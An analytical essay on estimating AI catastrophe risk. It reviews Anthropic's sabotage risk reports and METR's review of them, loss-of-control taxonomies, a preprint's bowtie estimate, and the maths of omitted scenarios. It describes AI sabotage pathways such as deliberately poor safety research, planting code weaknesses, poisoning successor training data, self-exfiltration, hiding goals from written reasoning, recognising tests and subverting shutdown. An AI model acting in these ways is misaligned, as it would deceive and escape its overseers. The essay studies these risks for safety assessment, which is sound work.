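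An argument that relies on what a model cannot do stops holding as models improve. By the time Anthropic finalised the report in October 2025, it had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it said the report did not cover. Both had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested. Anthropic expects that near-future models may be able to subvert many of the assessments and safeguards it used for Opus 4.

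In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the report, lead author Bowman (2025) says that without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". Bowman also considers the traditional safety argument inadequate for today's models. That argument rests on limited capability, good alignment and outside control.

### Nine pathways and a verdict in words

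Anthropic also examined specific pathways because the general claims were not enough on their own. The analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The table describes the pathways in general terms and gives Anthropic's ratings of how much reassurance it draws from the model's apparent lack of dangerous inclinations and from monitoring and similar safeguards.

| Pathway | Harmful acts needed | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
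|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
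| Copying itself out and operating alone | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running without permission inside the company | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

For most pathways Anthropic also lists other moderate or strong factors, such as ordinary computer security.

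Each of the nine pathways is an intermediate event that could make a catastrophe more likely later, not a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic found it more productive to work at this level, and it expects the overwhelming majority of the risk it set out to assess to pass through one of these events or a similar one that the same safeguards would address. Putting a number on the final harm would therefore require estimating both the chance of each event and the chance that catastrophe follows, and the report does neither.

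Anthropic called its list of nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against every pathway on it would give reasonably high assurance overall. It chose them to support an argument that the risk is low, whereas SaferAI wanted typical and damaging attacks and chose its nine cyber scenarios to represent parts of a risk. Both approaches require a judgment about how much of the risk lies outside the list, and neither organisation estimated that share.

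Seven of the nine pathways take place mainly inside Anthropic. The company expects its models to get their most powerful tools and access there first, and large amounts of computing power to be easiest to reach there. It also expects that goals such as self-preservation are most likely to come up there, and that sabotage there would have the greatest effect on the future of AI. It considers other settings only briefly, in the last two pathways. An analyst at a hospital or power company could reasonably have drawn up a different list.

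The report excludes threats in which people intend the harm and play a central part, because they belong to misuse. It also excludes flattering users and cheating on coding tests, which count as misalignment but not as sabotage. Anthropic treats sabotage as a wider category than loss of control because it expects loss of control to come about through sabotage. This approach would leave out a slow transfer of power to AI systems in which no system does anything its developer did not intend. It also seems to leave out plain malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues regard as a separate cause of loss of control.

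Leaks count as a pathway to catastrophe only if Anthropic's success as a company reduces the danger from AI. Anthropic states this assumption openly, but a critic who believed the opposite would remove the row on leaks. Anthropic says leaks are the pathway it is least able to rule out, but also the one furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

The ratings follow from how often a model would have to misbehave and how hard the acts would be. A pathway that requires complex acts is less worrying because Opus 4 makes visible mistakes. If it requires many acts, a model would need a persistent goal, and Anthropic's audits should have found signs of one. Leaks require neither, so these points give little reassurance about them. Anthropic also writes that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important uses, modify it heavily or monitor it much more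 closely. The number of attempts therefore depends on how the developer responds to the earlier ones it detects, unlike the roughly steady stream of phishing emails in a cyber model.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think the pathways were understood well enough for people to agree on a precise estimate. Its report does include some rougher quantities. For example, Anthropic estimated that deliberately poor work by the model was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard.

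The words in the table cannot be used as factors in a calculation. Two independent "moderate" safeguards cut the risk a hundredfold if "moderate" means a tenfold reduction, but only ninefold if it means a threefold one. Anthropic's report does not define the term numerically.

### What METR disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the main outside check on this work. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team and some unpublished evidence. It agreed with the verdict, and also that low risk on all nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall. It raised no significant objection to the choice of pathways, but found the two about safety research too narrow because they mainly cover how well the model carries out experiments and include too little about its influence over which research a team pursues.

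METR classed three of its disagreements as significant. It thought Opus 4 might have misaligned goals without revealing them in its written reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from revealing them. It also thought the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic allowed for, which would weaken the evidence about its goals. Finally, it could not tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of the acts in some pathways, mainly targeted sabotage of research and corruption of training data. That judgement matters because the argument from inability applies only to difficult acts.

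Questions from an outside reviewer can lead a developer to correct its report. Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Between drafts, METR's list of issues fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor.

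METR's check of Anthropic's answers was limited. It wanted to interview employees to confirm them but had spoken to only one by publication. It could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the document before publication, though it made no changes.

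METR wrote that its main disagreement had "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion. A rating in words is too coarse to show such a small change. METR calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the same document, and readers cannot tell whether the difference means anything.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. In February 2026 Anthropic published a second sabotage report, on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. It again left out threats in which human intent is central and again found the risk "very low but not negligible". The list now had eight pathways. Because the two reports use nearly the same wording, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen fivefold, fallen or stayed the same.

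METR agreed with this verdict too but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In the 2025 report, Anthropic had excluded most evidence from after the release of Opus 4 so that the argument could also apply to later models. Evidence from use is valuable, but it mainly rules out frequent incidents. Five weeks without an incident would exclude, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about one every 12 days. A model that caused a disaster once in 20 years would almost certainly cause none in five weeks.

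### Maps without numbers

Other analysts describe how people might lose control without rating how likely it is. Chin separates sudden from gradual loss of control. In the sudden version, a single highly capable AI system pursues a plan that ends in catastrophe. In the gradual version, many systems take over more and more of the economy until people can no longer earn a living or make the decisions that matter, though nobody intended that outcome.

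Chin draws a chain from hazard to consequence for each version of loss of control. The sudden one, taken from a work of fiction, runs from a superintelligent AI, through its acquisition of weapons, to human extinction. People who worry about sudden loss of control seldom write out concrete scenarios. They usually argue that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek power. If both ideas are right, catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence, whatever the details. Most of the effort therefore goes into preventing such a system or aligning it with human wishes, and little into working out the steps that an estimate would need.

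Chin draws analogies from history. The 1973 coup in Chile shows how quickly an established government can lose control to a coordinated group that plans in secret. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Trading programs set off the crash by reacting to one another, but the market had taken years to become so dependent on them. These cases make the two versions easier to picture but provide no rate, since nobody knows how many other governments or markets to count as having faced a comparable danger. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities and presents each chain as only one of many possible scenarios.

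Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by outcome. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, which is how hard the harm would be to stop once it had begun. They divided the chart into three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

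The chart's severity scale has dollar equivalents. A score of 62 corresponds to $1.4 billion and the maximum score of 100 to $555 trillion, about 400,000 times as much. An average over the whole range would therefore depend almost entirely on the probability of the most extreme cases. Separate estimates for each degree of loss of control would be more useful than a single figure, but Stix and colleagues say they do not estimate the risk quantitatively or assess how likely the specific scenarios are.

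Although the taxonomy contains no probabilities, it also leaves out human disempowerment, the hardest scenario to quantify, because that scenario is so uncertain. This removes much of what Chin calls gradual loss of control.

Because researchers understand a model's abilities and inclinations poorly, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where it is deployed, what tools it has and what permissions it gets. This advice does not depend on an estimate, since an organisation can apply the old security rule of granting only the access a task requires without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. It would still need some idea of the risk to decide how much convenience to give up.

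Analysts who decline to estimate probabilities can still make claims about them. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably become vulnerable to loss of control as it gives AI systems more access and more important work. They think that society would then very likely face such a threat at some point. This is a strong prediction, but it would be very hard to prove wrong because they give no period or probability.

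### An estimate of 12.8%

A preprint posted in June 2026 does estimate a 12.8% chance that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The estimate comes from a bowtie diagram, a tool from industrial safety with the feared event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The causes are six threats: runaway self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment (a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals), values that nobody can correct later, subverted shutdown mechanisms, and malicious misuse. Between each threat and the event stand two or three barriers, such as containment or international rules. The probability of losing control is

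$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{6} t_i \prod_j f_{ij}$$

where *t* is the probability that a threat arises and *f* the probability that a barrier fails to stop it. Deceptive alignment, for example, has a probability of 20%, and its three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time. Multiplying the four figures gives 2.7%. The other threats contribute between about 1.5 and 2.5 points each. To express uncertainty, the preprint's authors gave every input a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 draws.

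An interval three points wide is hard to believe for an event that has never happened, over more than 40 years, in a technology that changes every few months. It is narrow because the simulation draws its 23 inputs independently, so a high draw for one tends to offset a low draw for another. Independent draws would suit unrelated measurements, but these inputs are judgements, many of them from the same few documents, and a document that is too optimistic about one barrier is probably too optimistic about others. The same barrier can also appear under several threats. Alignment techniques guard against three of the six, and if they fail for one, they may well fail for all three.

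The published input ranges are enough to test how much it matters whether the inputs vary independently. At the extremes, the formula gives about 4% with every input at its low end and about 30% with every input at its high end. If the inputs vary together over the same ranges, the 90% interval runs from roughly 6% to 23%, more than five times as wide as when they vary independently. The paper's sensitivity analysis also casts doubt on the published interval, because moving only the six threat probabilities to the ends of their ranges gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%.

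The interval does not allow for mistakes in the list of threats. Anthropic's reports would exclude malicious misuse, because it involves people weaponising a system that works as intended. Removing its contribution of about 2.5 points lowers the total to about 10.4%, below the bottom of the interval. Adding a seventh threat of average size would raise the total to about 15%, above the top. The number of barriers is also a choice. Misuse has only two, and adding a third that failed half the time would halve its contribution.

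The ranges are weakly supported. The paper notes that many of its inputs are inferred, with no source stating the figure. Its figure for how often containment fails draws partly on informal experiments in which one person, playing an AI, tried to talk another into letting it out. The paper presents the agreement between 12.8% and expert opinion as somewhat reassuring, but its inputs were derived from expert opinion, so agreement was likely.

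The calculation of consequences appears to contain a mistake. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 and concludes that safeguards would probably keep the harm modest even after a loss of control. However, its formula multiplies the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. The score is therefore low mainly because loss of control is unlikely in the model, and it is not evidence that the harm afterwards would be modest. Without that factor, the published inputs add up to about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula sums six overlapping consequences.

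The preprint is still useful as a list of assumptions. A reader who thinks deceptive alignment has a probability of 2% instead of 20% can change the figure and see the total fall by about 2.4 points, which would be impossible if the preprint had only rated the risk "very low".

### Whether a poor number is better than none

People who prefer to describe risk in words can point to the preprint as evidence that numbers do harm. A figure with a decimal place and a narrow interval looks like a measurement, and a hurried reader may remember only the figure. If executives or regulators adopt it, they may stop asking about the pathways the model left out. A company could also choose favourable inputs and present the result as science.

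Numerical estimates are most useful when events can correct them, and events mostly cannot correct estimates of loss of control. Murray and colleagues note that if a cyber model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage does not rise, its makers know to review the model. They hope security firms will be able to check one of their predictions, that ransomware attacks per gang will increase. No comparable test exists for an estimate of whether a single event will happen before 2070, because if the event never happens, that fits an estimate of 12.8% about as well as one of 0.1%.

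Developers also have a reason to be cautious about giving numbers. Murray and colleagues observe that high confidence in an overall safety claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on. If Anthropic were 95% sure of each of its three general claims, and they were independent, it would be only 86% sure of all three together. That would not mean a 14% chance of disaster, because a false claim need not lead to one. The figure would still look bad next to a description of the risk as "very low", so a company that expected hostile headlines might reasonably publish only the description.

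Verbal ratings are no easier to check than numerical estimates, and they are harder to use. Analysts can't compare "very low" with a risk tolerance of one in a million, or add it to an estimate of cyber damage. In practice, when someone totals a model's risks, they count the domains with figures and treat loss of control as zero, even though nobody who writes "not negligible" believes the risk is zero. The people most worried about loss of control should perhaps be the most troubled by this.

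Anthropic says it omitted a number because its staff could not reach consensus on a precise estimate, but an estimate need not be precise, and an expert panel doesn't need a consensus. In the procedure SaferAI follows, the organisers combine the individual answers and keep the spread. Anthropic could have published the range of its experts' estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest. If one specialist thought the chance was one in a million and another one in a hundred, readers would learn more from seeing that disagreement than from a verbal description both could accept.

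A compromise is to use broad bands. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that assigns each scenario a likelihood band and a severity level, using steps that span orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. Suppose each of Anthropic's nine pathways had a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If the pathways did not overlap, the total would lie between about 0.1% and 0.9%. That range is too wide to settle a close decision, but it shows that the total would exceed a limit of one in a million and stay below a limit of 5%. The bands would have to reflect the actual uncertainty, which in this domain probably means that some would cover several orders of magnitude.

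METR's advice to Anthropic would help whichever form the estimate takes. METR asked the company to identify the evidence that would have changed its conclusion had the results been different, and to make more predictions about how its models would perform before testing them. If a new model then did much better than Anthropic had predicted, outsiders would have a reason to doubt the safety argument long before any catastrophe.

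## What an omitted pathway does to the total

Suppose a risk domain contains *N* scenarios that do not overlap, and analysts model only the first *M* of them. If scenario *i* causes expected harm of *hᵢ* a year, the true total is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{M} h_i + \sum_{i=M+1}^{N} h_i$$

The analysts add up the expected values for the scenarios they included and leave out the rest. As long as none of the missing values is negative, the reported figure is a lower bound on the true total. This holds even if the scenarios influence one another, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values.

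A total that omits a pathway may not be a lower bound if the estimates for the modelled scenarios are too high. A team that overestimates ransomware losses by $5 billion and leaves out $2 billion of espionage reports a total that is $3 billion too high. Even a valid lower bound doesn't show how much is missing, which could be 1% of the total or 95%.

Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop on risk modelling with 22 experts, write that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. They think such figures still help people identify the dominant pathways and compare interventions, but they want upper bounds or worst cases for setting thresholds or giving assurances of safety. Lower bounds may be less useful for comparing interventions than Jackson and colleagues think. Suppose one safeguard prevents $3 million of modelled harm, and another prevents $2 million of modelled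 harm plus $4 million in a scenario that nobody modelled. An analyst who relies on the model will choose the first safeguard, although the second prevents twice as much harm.

### Three pathways and a limit of 1%

Some decision-makers would rather know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount than the expected loss, as Murray and colleagues point out. That chance follows a slightly different formula. If pathway *i* leads to a catastrophe in a given year with probability *pᵢ*, and the pathways are independent, then the chance that none of them does is the product of all the (1 − *pᵢ*). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

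$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose a domain has three modelled pathways, with invented yearly probabilities of 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The formula gives a total of 1 − (0.997 × 0.998 × 0.999), or 0.599%. Simple addition gives nearly the same total, 0.6%, because two catastrophes in the same year would be very rare. If the risk tolerance is 1% a year, the activity passes.

Now add a fourth pathway that the analysts left out. The result depends on its size:

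| Yearly probability of the omitted pathway | Total | Compared with a tolerance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599% | Within |
| 0.01% | 0.609% | Within |
| 0.4% | 0.997% | Just within |
| 2% | 2.587% | Far over |

The verdict changes if the omitted probability *q* exceeds about 0.40%, because 0.99401 × (1 − *q*) then falls below 0.99. A single omitted pathway with that probability would be more probable than any of the three listed. If the analysts are good at spotting the most probable pathways, they are unlikely to have missed it.

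Several small omissions can have the same effect, though. Forty missing pathways of 0.01% each would leave the total just under the limit, and a forty-first would push it over. If the modelled total were closer to the limit, at 0.95%, a single omitted pathway of just over 0.05% would reverse the verdict.

Real pathways are rarely independent, but when each one is unlikely, dependence can raise the total only slightly above the figure for independent pathways. The chance that at least one of the three occurs is between 0.3%, the largest single probability, and 0.6%, the sum of all three, however they are related. Assuming independence gives a figure close to 0.6%.

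Assuming independence can cause a much larger error inside a pathway where several barriers must all fail. The June 2026 preprint on loss of control multiplied a 20% probability of deceptive alignment by the failure rates of three barriers, the lowest of them 45%, to get 2.7%. With the same four figures, the true probability could be as high as 9% if the barriers tend to fail together, or zero if at least one always holds.

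*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends reporting the whole range of plausible outcomes, because assumptions the evidence doesn't support can lead to overconfident conclusions. Most AI risk models instead assume that their parameters are independent, partly because checking for connections takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be connected, and a model with ten has 45.

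Adding up separate scenarios can also miss harm that arises only when they combine. An attack on a hospital's computers does more damage if another attack has just cut the city's power, and a total that counts the two attacks separately can leave out the extra damage. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, argue that even the best safety analyses struggle with such cascades and with risks that change as networks grow more connected.

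### When a scenario stands for a class

The calculations above count each scenario only for itself. Modellers often intend a scenario to represent a wider class, so that one ransomware attack stands for ransomware in general. Adding up the modelled figures is then a mistake, because each one first has to be scaled up to the size of its class:

$$R = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

The weight *wᵢ* is the harm from the whole class divided by the harm from the modelled scenario. If the modelled attack accounts for a tenth of all ransomware losses, its weight is 10.

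Analysts who cannot estimate every weight can use a single coverage share for the domain and divide the modelled total by it. A share of 0.5 doubles the total, and a share of 0.2 multiplies it by five. Readers cannot make either adjustment to SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios without weights or a coverage share.

A rough estimate of the coverage share can still be useful. In the example with three pathways, the activity passes only if those pathways cover at least about 60% of the risk. Experts who disagreed over whether coverage was 70% or 90% could still agree that the activity passes. If their estimates ranged from 30% to 90%, the model would not have settled the question.

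An analyst can also leave the estimate unchanged and scale down the limit, as Murray and colleagues suggest. Suppose a regulator would accept $10 billion a year in added harm from cyberattacks and allots $3 billion of that to ransomware. If the modelled scenario represents a tenth of ransomware, its limit is $300 million a year. The analyst then works out how strong the safeguards must be to keep the scenario below that limit, and measures whether the existing ones are strong enough. This is arithmetically equivalent to adjusting the estimate, but the assumption about coverage becomes part of the limit, where a reader may be less likely to look for it. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a limit should decide which scenarios it covers before deciding how much risk to accept.

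A coverage share based on past losses can be wrong for the future, because AI may change losses from modelled and unmodelled scenarios by different amounts. Suppose losses in a domain total $10 billion a year, and the modelled scenarios account for half. AI then doubles the losses in the modelled half, to $10 billion, and quadruples them in the other half, to $20 billion. Dividing the new modelled figure by the old coverage share gives $20 billion, a third less than the true total of $30 billion.

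### A second route inside a scenario

Omitting one of the attackers' routes within a scenario has the same effect. In the invented ransomware case from the first section, a gang had a 20% chance of getting into the network and, once inside, a 20% chance of completing the remaining steps, so the attack succeeded 4% of the time. Suppose the gang can also try a second way in, with its own independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%. The attack now succeeds 7.2% of the time, and the expected harm rises from $8 million to $14.4 million a year.

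The analyst has to combine the two routes before the later steps they share. Treating them as two complete attacks with a 4% chance each would give 7.84%, which is too high because both depend on those steps. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared steps only once.

The leak term, which Murray and colleagues set to zero, allows for routes that nobody has listed. If unlisted methods gave the gang a 5% chance of getting in, the total chance of entry would rise from 20% to 24%, and the expected harm would rise by a fifth.

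Omitting a route can make the estimate too high, rather than too low, when an attacker has to commit to one method. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who can smuggle data out over the network or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but who risks exposure by trying both. The right figure is then the average of the two routes' success rates, weighted by how often attackers choose each. If the modelled route works 20% of the time and half of attackers choose another that works 10% of the time, the correct figure is 15%, but a model without the second route gives 20%.

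### When omissions do not lower the figure

The lower-bound result assumes that the missing terms add harm, but some of them reduce it. SaferAI's models include attackers' use of AI but not companies' use of it for defence. Murray and colleagues left out defensive uses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, which may be right for a year or two. In the ransomware case with AI, gangs got into the network 25% of the time and the expected harm was $24 million. If hospitals also used AI to catch phishing emails and cut that rate to 18%, the expected harm would fall to about $17 million.

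The same models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues say they could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they left this factor out because people can still get around them on leading systems. If the gangs had a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected uplift in the example would fall from $16 million to $8 million.

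Using the worst case to represent a whole class of attacks also inflates the total. Suppose there are 20 attacks of some type each year, and the worst plausible one costs $50 million while the average costs $5 million. An analyst who multiplies the worst-case cost by 20 gets $1 billion a year, ten times the true figure. The total might be too high even if many other attack types are missing from the list.

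Adding the probabilities of overlapping scenarios counts the same harm more than once. If one pathway has a probability of 0.3%, another has 0.2%, and half of the second's probability comes from events also included in the first, the chance that at least one occurs is 0.4%, not 0.5%. SaferAI's two models involving stolen passwords could overlap. If an analyst adds them without checking, the double counting could hide the effect of an omitted pathway on the total.

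Relative uplift in the modelled scenarios can overstate uplift across the whole domain, because SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. If such scenarios account for $10 billion of the $50 billion of harm in a domain, and AI triples their harm while changing nothing else, the total rises to $70 billion, a factor of 1.4. Applying the factor of three to the whole domain would give $150 billion. The $20 billion increase is still a valid lower bound on the harm AI adds to the domain, but the factor of three is not a valid lower bound on the domain's relative uplift.

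Averaging ratios can exaggerate the growth in total harm even without this selection. If one scenario grows from $100 million to $400 million and another from $10 billion to $11 billion, the average of the two ratios is 2.55, but combined harm has risen by only 13%. SaferAI reports a separate ratio for each scenario, and averaging them into a single number could overstate the total increase in the same way.

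### Allowing for what is missing

The simplest allowance for an omitted pathway is a residual term, but its value is hard to choose. In a basic version of the Bayesian calculation that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, the analyst starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* years without an event, the estimate for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). After ten such years the estimate is 8.3%, far above the 1% limit. It would take 246 such years for the residual to fall below the 0.40% that the three-pathway example can accommodate.

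That starting assumption is much too pessimistic for catastrophes, most of which have yearly probabilities far below 50%. A more reasonable one would give a smaller residual, but with such a short record, the residual depends largely on which assumption the team chooses. The team can at least publish the value it chose and show the residual for several others.

Some methods calculate the residual from the model's own output. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) describes a system that uses rules to rate how plausible each category of a hazardous event is, on a scale where 1 means fully plausible. If no category reaches 1, the shortfall goes into a category called "unsure", so a best score of 0.7 gives "unsure" 0.3. This works because the system can detect when the inputs fit its rules badly. A list of AI scenarios has no equivalent signal, because the total is calculated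 the same way whether or not the list is complete.

A more general correction allows for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific estimate gives the probability of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Call the estimate *e*, the chance that the reasoning is flawed *f*, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed *d*. The full probability is

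$$(1 - f)\,e + f\,d$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flawed argument adds one in a million to the total. The total is then about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

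Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in an argument is, if anything, optimistic. One analysis, after correcting for how closely different journals are examined, estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted, and many flawed papers never are. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. The safety argument for one particle collider took around 30 steps. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, which is far larger than the collider's estimated risk of less than two in a billion a year.

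"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws in a risk assessment into those in the background theory, the model and the calculations. One of its examples of a bad model is an omitted pathway. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers missed the reaction even though they understood the physics in general and the stakes gave them good reason to be careful.

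The correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to leading-edge experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small. When the original estimate is large, Ord and colleagues say, the correction might turn 10% into 10.001%, a negligible change.

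AI misuse estimates tend to fall between these extremes. In the three-pathway example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an arithmetic error would hardly change the 0.599% total, even if the true risk were 3% when the error occurred. The analysts are much more likely to have left out a pathway. If there were a 20% chance that they had missed an important one, and the true risk were 3% in that case, the overall risk would be 0.8 × 0.599% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 1.08%, and the activity would fail. In this example, it would fail whenever the chance of such an omission was above about one in six, and few teams modelling a new technology could honestly claim a lower chance than that.

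Uncertainty about an argument can raise or lower the risk estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that for an ordinary figure, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher. For a figure of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. At 0.6%, the direction depends on what the analyst thinks has gone wrong. Adding a missing pathway would raise the figure, and correcting an overestimate of the number of attackers would lower it.

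Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments reduce this kind of doubt, which critics might also say never ends because every correction could itself be wrong. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, gave three arguments, with each later one covering cases in which the previous one is wrong. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. The second was that black holes that did not evaporate would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. The third was that, if they did lose it, they would grow too slowly to matter, as the long lives of dense stars showed.

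Jackson and colleagues recommend building several AI risk models with different structures and combining their results, as weather forecasters do, to show policymakers both an estimate and a range. Systematically re-running one model under many assumptions also shows the spread. Neither method accounts for a pathway that every version leaves out. For example, cyber risk models that all start from the same published list of attacks could produce similar estimates that are all too low.

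Analysts could instead ask experts for the total directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for human-caused epidemics, and compare the answer with the sum of the listed pathways. If experts put the total risk in the three-pathway example at 1.1%, the implied risk from unlisted pathways would be about 0.5%. The analysts could then ask the experts which pathways they had in mind and add them to the list.

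### Whether itemised models lose what matters most

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued, in an exchange with members of the SaferAI team, that direct estimates would probably be more accurate than SaferAI's models. He would describe the AI system to experts in detail and ask them to estimate the annual damage, instead of asking about single attack steps. He also supported asking them to explain their reasoning, with explicit models if they liked, because this makes the estimates easier to audit.

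The SaferAI team replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. They also cited a textbook on expert judgement, which refers to studies from the 1980s and 1990s that favour breaking questions down. They conceded that those studies might not apply to this kind of model, and that the gain in accuracy might disappear when the narrow answers are combined into a total.

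Roger did not accept ease of agreement as a reason to use experts' answers only for the parts. He argued that if experts agree on the parts but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Limiting their answers to the parts hides that disagreement, because the organisers choose how to combine them. The team answered that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. If asked for a total, they might each have a different scenario in mind, and their answers would differ for reasons unrelated to the risk. The team acknowledged that averaging over those interpretations might be an advantage.

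Roger's main concern was that the models leave out what he called "crucial considerations", any one of which could change the total enormously. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals may attempt it. Defenders who lose a lot of money will spend more on security, and the easiest victims may already have been hit. Governments or AI companies might intervene drastically if losses soared. AI could make new kinds of attack possible and also help companies find flaws in their own software. He thought an expert can allow for all of this when estimating the total, but not when estimating a single step.

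Multiplying the average number of attackers by their average success rate can underestimate the number of successful attacks if higher profits attract more attackers. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very useful for some crime, in which case 40 gangs each attack once and succeed 10% of the time. Otherwise, ten gangs each attack once and succeed 2% of the time. Multiplying the averages, 25 gangs and 6%, gives 1.5 successful attacks. The expected number is 2.1, because more gangs attack when attacks are more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not capture the link between profit and the number of attackers.

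The team agreed that the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are fixed and do not let attackers and defenders respond to each other. They could represent some of the links between factors, but experts would have to estimate more figures, and poor estimates might make the model worse. They also doubted that experts would account for these responses better if asked for a total instead. They intended the itemised model to help identify where the risk comes from and which defences to strengthen, which a single figure for annual damage does not do.

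Roger still thought narrow estimates were useful as inputs to a broader judgement about the total. The team said it would like to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to calibrate the itemised ones, but had so far lacked the time and the money to pay enough cybersecurity experts. There will be no good evidence on which method misses more until someone tries both with comparable panels on the same attacks. Adding a residual term would not answer Roger's objection, because some of the considerations he listed would raise the total and others, such as better defences, would lower it.

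## How well scenario lists have matched what happened

A residual term depends on someone's judgement of how much a list leaves out. Psychologists have found that people judge this poorly. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees* by giving students a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The students divided 100 delayed trips among the branches.

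### The missing branches

The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups of students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone was told in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students who noticed the gaps should have assigned the delays from the missing branches to "all other problems".

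The same researchers later reported the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). It also covers a repeat with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group (number of people) | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (93) | None | 7.8% | |
| Students (29) | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
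| Students (26) | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics (13) | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics (16) | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up what people with the full tree assigned to the removed branches and to "all other problems". Nobody counted real breakdowns, so the comparison is with other people's judgements.

The students whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief branches assigned only about a sixth of the delays from those causes to "all other problems". They spread the rest over the remaining branches, whose combined share rose from 53% to 86%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that cars fail to start less often overall.

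Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing delays to "all other problems". But the groups were small, and the mechanics' figure for that category was still only half of what it should have been.

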